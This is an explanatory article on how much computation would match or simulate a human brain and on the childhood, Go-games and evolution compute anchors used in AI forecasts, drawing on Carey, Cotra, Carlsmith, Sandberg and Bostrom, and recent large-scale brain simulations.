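# How much computing would AI need to match a brain, a childhood or evolution?

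## What is being compared when AI training is measured against a brain?

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs. AI developers use much of it for training, the process that produces an AI system, and forecasters have looked for something in nature to compare that amount with. They have used the calculation a human brain does during childhood, the calculation a brain-sized system would do if it learned as slowly as a certain Go-playing program, and the calculation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The human brain is the only known example of a general intelligence, so the amount of calculation needed to produce it may help in estimating how much an artificial one would need, though how much it helps is disputed. Published totals run from about 10^22 to more than 10^51 operations, and even a correct total would not show whether anyone knows how to use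 that much calculation well.

### Units

AI researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (Our World in Data, 2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The computer holds the numbers in a form like scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. FLOP measure the total amount of work, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measure speed. Computer hardware and estimates of the brain are rated in FLOP/s. Many authors write FLOPS for the speed and FLOPs for the plural of FLOP, and the two are easy to confuse.

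A slow computer can do as much work as a fast one if it runs longer. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, put the speed of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, at roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed, Fugaku would need 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. A machine a tenth as fast would need more than nine months.

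Some of the literature uses a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a computer does in one day at 10^15 operations per second. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) likens it to the kilowatt-hour. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. According to Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days to train, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Such figures are estimates. OpenAI either counted the operations in a system's design or multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and a guess at how much of their capacity was used. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small next to the uncertainty about the brain.

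FLOP counts also leave out memory and the movement of data. In Open Philanthropy's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith points out that a computer's arithmetic units sit idle if it cannot store information and move it around quickly enough. Carlsmith assumes that memory and the rest are adequate, so the figures cannot be used to identify which actual machine could do a brain's work. A brain estimate in FLOP/s is the speed a computer would need, either to match what a brain can do or to simulate how the brain does it, and simulation may need far more. The estimate does not imply that neurons perform floating-point arithmetic.

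### Running a system and training it

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the network processes examples and an algorithm adjusts those numbers to improve the results. People can then run the trained network as often as they like, and each use takes much less computing than training did.

Training a network takes far more computation than using it once. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, ResNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories, takes about 23 billion FLOP to classify one image. To train it, its developers put 1.2 million images through it 128 times. Each training pass took about three times as much computation as classifying an image, because the computer also had to work out corrections to the network. Training therefore took roughly 10^19 FLOP, some 460 million times as much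 as a single use.

Early forecasts of human-level AI dealt almost entirely with the computing needed to run an AI, rather than to train it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that 10^14 instructions per second would match a brain. He extended the trend in computer prices and projected that a machine of that speed would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) similarly used a range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach the bottom of it between 2004 and 2008 and the top between 2015 and 2024.

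Moravec and Bostrom both considered learning, but neither included training compute in his forecast dates. Moravec expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the training and pass the results to the robots as finished programs. Bostrom imagined machines that learn as a child does, and noted that training time rose steeply with the size of a network. But he treated learning as a software problem that neuroscience might solve in about fifteen years.

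The debate of the time helps explain the omission. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI research, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the machines were hopelessly slow. The argument was over whether AI needed faster hardware or better theory, so there was no obvious reason to estimate the computing needed for learning. In a published exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), Moravec proposed to develop the software by building up robots in stages that would parallel the evolution of the human brain, but he again gave no figure for the computing involved.

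In 2005 Bostrom added a postscript noting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had exceeded Moravec's figure for the brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* in Astral Codex Ten, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later blamed Moravec's error on the missing training phase, and placed the right measure of training somewhere between a childhood and evolution. Moravec's remark about factory computers makes it a little too strong to say he ignored training, but the criticism of his arithmetic is fair, because his predicted date depended on the price of the machine that runs the program.

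By 2018 machine learning had shifted the question from how fast a brain runs to how much compute it takes to produce a capable mind. OpenAI argued that the compute used to train a single model was the number most likely to track the power of the best systems, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre. A single training run also matters economically, because developers can train a network once and copy it, whereas every child has to be educated from the start. Training also bears on the old objection that hardware is useless without software, because in Carlsmith's phrase it "turns computation and data" into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. An estimate of training compute therefore includes part of what it takes to create the software.

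### Three milestones and a common formula

Carey published a set of answers in a July 2018 guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts. The human-childhood milestone is the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. The AlphaGo Zero-games milestone is the compute needed to simulate a brain for roughly 300 years, which is how long a person playing one game an hour would take to play 2.5 million games, the number AlphaGo Zero needed to become superhuman. The brain-evolution milestone is the compute needed to simulate all nervous systems over their evolutionary history.

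All of them come from one multiplication:

total compute = compute per second × seconds of experience × number of learners

The compute for a childhood is an estimate of the brain's compute per second, multiplied by eighteen years of experience and by one learner. Carey's middle brain estimate is 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s, and eighteen years contain 6,570 days, so the product is about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days. The Go milestone changes only the length of the experience. All three factors change for evolution, because each animal computes far less than a human, but the experience lasts hundreds of millions of years and the learners are all the animals alive at any one time.

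Two years later Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the childhood and evolution milestones part of a much longer forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calls them the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor (TAI is transformative AI). In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said the forecast is based on the cost of training one model that would bring about a change like the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it were working everywhere. The research group Epoch AI summarizes the biological side of the method as the question of how much compute went into "training" the human brain. The answer depends on whether that training lasted for one life or since the first neurons, and on how much computing went on at each moment. Cotra's report has no counterpart to the Go milestone. Its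 four other anchors start from the brain's computing speed and use trends in machine learning to project how much training data a system of that size would need.

| Milestone | Compute per second (FLOP/s) | Experience | Learners | Total (FLOP) | Total (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human childhood, Carey | 10^18 | 18 years | 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 7 million |
| AlphaGo Zero games, Carey | 10^18 | about 300 years | 1 | 9 × 10^27 | about 100 million |
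| Brain evolution, Carey | 1 to 10^10 per neuron | 1 billion years | 10^25 neurons | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 |
| Lifetime anchor, Cotra | 10^15 | 10^9 seconds (32 years) | 1 | 10^24 | about 12,000 |
| Evolution anchor, Cotra | 10^4 per animal | 10^16 seconds | 10^21 animals | 10^41 | about 10^21 |

Carey's estimate for a childhood is almost 600 times Cotra's, although Cotra allows fourteen more years for growing up. They differ because Carey's middle value for the brain is the computing needed to simulate neurons in some electrical detail, while Cotra starts from a lower figure for matching what the brain can do. For evolution, Cotra counts animals, but Carey counts neurons and gives a range with no central value.

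The lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP is also only a starting point. Cotra put the median requirement under that hypothesis about 1,000 times higher to allow for the inefficiency of machine learning in 2020, and the 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP in Epoch AI's summary includes a similar adjustment. Comparing a training run with "the lifetime anchor" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which number they mean.

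### What it means to reach a milestone

The claim that AI has reached the human-childhood milestone could mean any of three things. It may mean that a developer can put as much compute into one training run as a human brain uses during childhood. It may mean that this much compute is enough to produce a humanlike mind, given the right algorithm. Or it may mean that existing algorithms would produce such a mind if they had that much compute. People easily confuse these claims, but the evidence for each is quite different.

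Whether the compute is available depends on chips, money and engineering. The total number of chips in the world is not enough to determine this because, as OpenAI noted, developers can split the training of one model among only so many processors.

Carey sets out the conditions under which a childhood's worth of compute would suffice. If an AI had a learning algorithm about as efficient as a human's in its use of compute and data, similar built-in knowledge, similar data to learn from, and enough compute to simulate a brain for eighteen years, it should be able to learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old can. With those conditions, the claim is hard to deny, since the brain already learns this way. But an engineer who has the compute may lack the other three. The built-in knowledge is a particular difficulty because evolution supplied it to the child, and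 the childhood total doesn't include the computation needed to produce it.

An amount of computing that is enough to match a brain may also be more than is necessary. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge, the only one of its kind, in a town that wants to build another. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Developers could therefore build a capable AI system before they reach a given milestone, and they could also reach the milestone without having built one.

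Whether existing algorithms would succeed is a question about machine learning that biology alone cannot answer. Cotra framed the whole forecast this way, estimating the compute that training would require with the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work to apply them. On that basis, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a probability of only about 5 per cent, partly because machine-learning systems need far more examples than people do. The forecast as a whole pointed to the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that this date no longer seems plausible.

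If Moravec's low brain estimate is right, a childhood comes to about 200 petaflop/s-days in Carey's calculation, and AlphaGo Zero used nine times that. On that estimate, the compute was available by 2018, but AlphaGo Zero played superb Go and could do nothing else a child learns to do. Reaching the milestone therefore does not produce general ability by itself. The compute might still suffice under Carey's conditions, because AlphaGo Zero met hardly any of them. It had a different algorithm, no human-like starting knowledge, and no experience of anything but Go.

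Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote on the blog Cold Takes that the world will probably go this century from having too little compute to run a human-sized model to having more than even quite conservative estimates require. If algorithms or training methods then become the obstacle, he argued, people will have strong incentives and several decades to remove it. This is a reason to expect the missing algorithms to follow the hardware at some point, but it doesn't show how long that would take.

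## How much computing does it take to match or simulate a human brain for one second?

A computer matches a brain if it performs the same tasks equally well, whereas simulating a brain means calculating what its cells do from moment to moment. A pocket calculator matches a person at long division without simulating any neurons. A complete simulation would presumably match the brain too, but much of its computation would go into details that don't affect how well it performs those tasks. Estimates for simulation therefore tend to be higher, ranging from about 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks every molecule. The most thorough study of matching, by Carlsmith, gives a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

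In the full report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs and outputs. One example is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another is to review, within a week, a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average reviewer would. Whether a machine that did these things would be conscious is a separate question. Carlsmith looked for a speed in FLOP/s that would be enough for any such task, and was wary of calling it the brain's "equivalent". If the old bridge in his analogy were made of steel, no particular number of bricks would be equivalent to it, although some number would certainly be enough to build a bridge.

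Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and drew on evidence about how the brain's cells work, what its better-understood parts do, how much energy it uses, and how quickly it moves information.

### Counting the signals between neurons

A human brain contains roughly 10^11 neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the cell fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels down a long fibre to the synapses, the neuron's junctions with other neurons, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Modellers often represent the size of that effect with a single number, the synaptic weight. The brain learns partly by changing these weights in response to experience.

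Carlsmith gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling these processes in just enough detail to reproduce the brain's performance. He argues that whatever happens inside a cell can affect performance only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that sends the right signals would therefore do the cell's job, even if it left out most of the chemistry. For the synapses, the cost is a product:

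FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and its neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. One FLOP per spike is enough to add a weight to the receiving neuron's running total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range for the whole brain. The upper figure of 1,000,000 is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard set of equations for a neuron's electrical behaviour. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary.

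The estimate also has to cover learning, and Carlsmith treats the amount of computing learning needs as a significant source of uncertainty. Several models of learning fall within the range, and a computer could update slow processes less often than it handles spikes. The brain also has signals outside this standard picture. Some chemicals diffuse through the tissue, non-neuronal cells called glia may take part in processing, and the electric fields of neurons may affect their neighbours. Carlsmith accepts that these mechanisms may matter but expects them to add little to the total, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise than ordinary spikes, or less obviously connected with performance.

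The assumed firing rate has a large effect on the result. Many earlier writers used the same multiplication with higher firing rates. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle took 10^15 synapses at ten impulses a second and got 10^16 operations per second. Bostrom got 10^17 in 1998 by assuming 5 × 10^14 synapses, 100 signals a second and five bits in each signal. At Carlsmith's firing rates, Bostrom's calculation would give only 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15. Carlsmith found that estimates of this type run from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because they use different firing rates and numbers of synapses. Their rough agreement is weak support for any of them, since they would all be wrong if a spike at a synapse were the wrong thing to count.

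A single neuron may do much more computation than these budgets allow, partly because its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, may compute too. The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed for this in 2005 with 1,000 calculations per spike at a synapse, which brought his upper estimate to 10^19 calculations per second. Carlsmith's highest figure of this kind comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 modelled a neuron's behaviour with a deep neural network. A brain's worth of such networks could require about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^10 for each neuron, ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's allowance. If a network of that size reproduces a neuron's behaviour, that much computing is enough for that neuron, but a smaller model might do as well. The brain's performance also may not depend on everything a neuron does.

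Other arguments suggest that less than 10^13 would be enough. Neurons are noisy, and many of them behave alike, so it may be wasteful to model each one. The brain also had to evolve from slow, unreliable parts that could grow inside a skull, and it could never be redesigned from scratch, whereas engineers have more freedom. Carlsmith is more convinced by the arguments that less would be enough than by the arguments that more is needed, though he adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is needed.

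### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

A second approach, Carlsmith's functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up the computing required to the whole brain. Moravec (1998) had earlier done this with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* treats each fibre as a detector of edges or motion in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a million detections took 100 million instructions. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, which makes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions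 per second for the whole brain.

Carey gives Moravec's estimate as 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which appears to be a conversion of Moravec's 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second). Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) compared MIPS and FLOP/s ratings across many historical computers and fitted a machine's speed in millions of FLOP/s as about 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. For 100 million MIPS, the formula gives almost exactly 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The factor of three between the figures therefore reflects the design of old computers rather than anything about the brain.

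Moravec's calculation has two weak points. First, the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus has not appeared, and adapt to different lighting. Second, the scaling factor is uncertain. In an earlier version of the estimate, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain, a tenth of the later figure. Carlsmith lists factors from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying the same 10^9 operations per second for the retina by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

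Newer models of the retina give higher estimates. Researchers have trained deep neural networks to predict when the retina's output cells will fire, and Carlsmith estimates that a full-sized version would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The same scaling factors give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that the range from the mechanistic method is too low. These networks predict responses to natural images better than some other models, but nobody has shown that the retina's task requires this much computing. The retina is also unrepresentative of the brain, since it is more specialized and changes less with experience.

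Carlsmith made a similar comparison between the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eye, and image-recognition software. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into categories, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize around ten images a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to keep pace. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the brain does comparable work and how much more computing a network would need to do that work as well as a person.

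In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, performs the task, and that the network would need 100 times as much computing to match human performance. That raises the requirement for this one task to 10^12 FLOP/s, and the whole brain's to 10^15 or 10^16. His more extreme guesses give a range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He calls these inputs very made-up, and the answer depends on them. Still, he notes that it is hard to get far above 10^17 with them. That would require supposing that a network running at human speed used only about a thousandth of the computing needed to model a hundredth of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive the signals.

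The writer and engineer Eric Drexler compared the brain with a wider set of AI systems, including speech recognition and machine translation. He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's basic functional capacity, according to a later update to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015). His comparisons have the same problem as those with the visual cortex, because it is hard to say how much of the brain a person uses to translate a sentence.

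### Limits from energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much ordinary computing anyone can do with that much power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy:

minimum energy per bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased, so the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If every FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on that power. At eight bits per FLOP the limit falls to about 10^21, and with the multiplication circuits in current chips it falls to about 10^19.

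This is a firm limit on an ordinary computer that runs on 20 watts, but it does not strictly limit how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what the brain does, because the brain may not work by erasing bits as a chip does. In theory, a machine can perform arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, and an ordinary computer might need many more FLOP to reproduce the result. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit. Several of the experts he spoke to were confident that biological tissue uses far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. He cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times that minimum. If the brain is anywhere near that wasteful, the true requirement is probably well under 10^21 FLOP/s.

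Carlsmith discusses the evidence from communication only briefly. How fast a brain moves information may give a clue to how much it can compute, since neither ability is much use without the other. Paul Christiano, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, loosely compared the brain with a single V100, a graphics processor (GPU) made by Nvidia, and found the brain's communication no better. That comparison suggests that 10^14 FLOP/s or less would be enough to match the brain. AI Impacts started from a benchmark that counts how many links in a network a computer can follow each second. They counted each spike at a synapse as one link and estimated that the brain handles 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. The eight supercomputers they examined had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow in a second, and the same ratio would give the brain between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.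 AI Impacts had not investigated whether the brain has a similar ratio, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

### How much confidence the figures deserve

Carlsmith concluded that, more likely than not, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. These probabilities are his personal judgements. He trained in philosophy, and he says that neuroscientists have no consensus. He also acknowledges that the experts he interviewed may have favoured lower estimates than the field as a whole.

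Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding detail, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before removing any. Experiments can't yet settle this, because nobody can record all of a neuron's inputs together with its output in a living animal, and nobody knows what tasks most circuits perform.

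Better recordings might not be enough either. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor that they could observe and manipulate completely. They found interesting patterns but could not give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information. If those methods cannot explain a chip that engineers fully understand, neuroscientists have little basis for saying which details of a brain a model could leave out.

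Carlsmith assumes that a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle perform any cognitive task a person can. The philosophers John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose have all expressed scepticism about this, and if they are right, no number of FLOP/s would be enough. A more common objection is that brains are analog, noisy and highly parallel, have no central clock, and depend on a body. These differences matter a good deal for simulating a brain, because the modeller has to decide which of them to include, but less for matching one, which requires only that some quantity of arithmetic can produce the same results.

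### How detailed would a simulation have to be?

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They use "emulation" for a one-to-one model of everything relevant in a brain, and "simulation" for a model that includes only some of its properties. Other writers use "simulation" for both. An emulation requires a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes over time, but it doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain produces intelligence.

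Whole-brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a cut-off below which the details average out. An engineer can predict what a program will do without following every electron in the chip, because the logic is insensitive to such small events. The brain may have a similar cut-off. It might lie at the synapse, for example, if a few numbers can stand in for the chemistry there. If no cut-off exists, emulation is infeasible.

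Nobody knows how detailed a brain simulation has to be, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed at several levels of detail. For each level, they multiplied the number of things a computer would have to track by the FLOP per update and the updates per second.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Number of items | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^15 |
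| Spiking network | Individual neurons, spikes and synapses | 10^15 connections | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small sections of each neuron | 10^16 variables | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | The same, plus concentrations of metabolites and signalling chemicals | 10^18 variables | 10^25 |
| Proteome | The same, plus proteins and gene expression | 10^19 variables | 10^26 |
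| Single molecules | The position and motion of each molecule | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The computing required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million. The participants had come to a workshop on brain emulation, so they were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Other modellers' figures also vary widely. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for detailed simulations of brain tissue, estimated in 2012 that a very detailed simulation of the brain would need 10^18 FLOP/s, and in 2018 that a molecular one would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

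The amount of computing a model needs depends mostly on how it represents each neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom took their figures from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who counted the operations needed to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity. The simplest spiking model, integrate-and-fire, adds up incoming signals until they reach a threshold, and needs 5 FLOP per millisecond, or 5,000 FLOP/s. Carey gives a rounder figure of 1,000 FLOP/s for extremely simple neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s, because it calculates how the flow of electrically charged atoms through the membrane changes the voltage.

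More computing does not always make a model more lifelike. Izhikevich's own model needs 13,000 FLOP/s, about a hundredth as much as Hodgkin-Huxley, and by his count it can reproduce 21 features of how real neurons fire, against 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley. However, it does not represent the physical causes of the firing. If only the timing of the spikes matters to the rest of the brain, an emulation using a model like this could need far less computing.

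Izhikevich's figures cover only the body of the neuron. A multi-compartment model divides the dendrites and the main fibre into short sections and solves the equations for each. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this multiplies the computing needed by 1,000 to 10,000. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron would then need 10^9 to 10^10 FLOP/s, and a brain of them 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The upper figure for one neuron is about the same as the computing needed for the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues used to simulate one.

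### Carey's median and the Hodgkin-Huxley model

Carey's middle brain estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s is the median of the figures that AI Impacts had collected. He says this is roughly what a simulation with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would need, and in a note he multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1.2 million FLOP/s each. But the product is 1.2 × 10^17, about an eighth of the figure he gives.

The roadmap gives a figure of about 10^18 in two places, and neither is for a brain of single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. The first is the spiking-network row in the table of levels, but that row's inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second multiply to 10^19. Carlsmith also noticed this inconsistency. The second is in an appendix, where Sandberg and Bostrom multiply 10^11 neurons by 10^4 compartments per neuron and 1,200 FLOP per compartment to get 1.2 × 10^18. They seem to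 have treated the FLOP needed to simulate a millisecond as the FLOP needed for a second. With the correct unit, that brain would need 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carey's 10^18 is still the median of the collected estimates, but the Hodgkin-Huxley model does not support it. The figure for 10^11 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons should be 1.2 × 10^17, which would also cut Carey's eighteen-year total to about an eighth. Simulating neurons with realistic branches would take something nearer 10^21. The difference between those two models is much larger than the factor-of-eight error.

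### What the largest simulations have run

As early as 2005, Izhikevich ran a model at the scale of a human brain, with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days. The number of neurons in a simulation is therefore not very informative without its speed and level of detail.

| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron |
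|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Single point |
| Random network, 2025 | 1,024 GPUs | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Single point |
| Human brain, 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Single point |

The mouse cortex simulation is the most detailed of these. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications led the teams that built it. According to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), the model covers 86 connected brain regions. It represents each neuron as a branching tree of compartments. A blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), reports that Fugaku took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. In a statement quoted by GeekWire (2025), Arkhipov called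 the project a technical milestone that makes much larger models look possible. The model leaves out the rest of the mouse's brain, and the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations Is Changing How We Study the Brain* shows the activity of a cortex at rest, with no task to perform.

This run can be used to check the estimates for detailed simulation. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the run's estimated performance as 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the machine kept that up for all 32 seconds, simulating one second of mouse cortex took about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. With the same amount of computing per neuron, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Scaling by synapses instead gives roughly 10^21 to 10^22. Both results are close to what Sandberg and Bostrom predicted in 2008 for simulating electrophysiology,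 and about a million times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain's abilities. The comparison is crude, because human and mouse neurons differ, but it suggests that the old estimates of the computing needed for simulation were about right.

Feng and colleagues simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. They used MRI scans to decide how many neurons to place in each small block of the brain and how strongly to connect the blocks. CerebroSim ran on 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This figure is the machine's speed. The total computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity also depends on how long the machine took to simulate that second.

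The neurons in CerebroSim are simple points that add up their inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold. The program assigns each synapse a random strength and delay, and the synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. They designed the model to reproduce the brain's resting activity, with and without epilepsy, and it does not perform the tasks that Carlsmith had in mind. An earlier project, the Digital Brain, also simulated 86 billion neurons, with 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 GPUs.

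According to 2025 accounts, a human-scale simulation on JUPITER, a European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, was still being planned. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes a project led by the neurophysicist Markus Diesmann to combine models of smaller brain regions into a simulation the size of a whole brain. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), which Diesmann co-wrote, estimates from memory use on smaller networks that JUPITER could hold 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, about as many as the human cortex has. The largest network the researchers actually ran had 230 million neurons. It ran on a different machine, and its neurons were connected at random rather than according to the brain's anatomy.

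A faithful simulation requires knowledge of how neurons behave as well as computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, few enough for a modern computer to simulate easily, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the problem, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. The modellers didn't know how the worm's cells respond to one another, and FLOP/s estimates don't include the work of finding that out.

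### Why memory often runs out before arithmetic

CerebroSim used about 1 per cent of the peak arithmetic capacity of its part of LineShine, and the mouse simulation used less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's. Most of the processors' capacity went unused while they waited, because of how a brain connects its cells.

When a simulated neuron fires, the computer has to look up thousands of synapses, find the neurons at the other end and adjust each of them. The arithmetic is trivial, but the neurons are scattered across memory, and fetching them takes much longer. Many are on other nodes, so the program also has to send messages. In CerebroSim, messages averaged 357 bytes. Network links of this type approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, and a message that short would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by bundling messages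 going the same way. They also used the natural delay of nerve signals, which gave the program time to send a spike before the target neuron needed it.

Storing the synapses is difficult. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a spiking model of the brain would fill 8,000 terabytes, at eight bytes for each of 10^15 connections. Izhikevich had far less memory than that in 2005, so his program regenerated the connections each time it needed them. CerebroSim uses a modern version of this method, which cut memory use to about a fifth in a test on a small part of the brain, but the full model still needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. The method works only because the synapses never change. If the simulated brain learned, its synapses would change with experience, and the computer would have to store those changes. Sandberg and Bostrom had already judged Izhikevich's model ill suited to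 emulation because it did not store its connections.

Golosio and colleagues met the same limits on GPUs. The size of their networks depended on how many connections fit in each GPU's memory, and they say the main bottleneck in large simulations of simple neurons is exchanging spikes between nodes. Arithmetic mattered little in their model of the macaque's visual areas. At 5,000 FLOP/s per neuron, its 4.1 million neurons need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron fired ten times a second and each spike arriving at a synapse took one FLOP, the 24 billion synapses would add about 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The 32 GPUs are rated at up to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s combined, thousands of times what the model seems to need, yet the simulation ran 15 times slower than a living brain.

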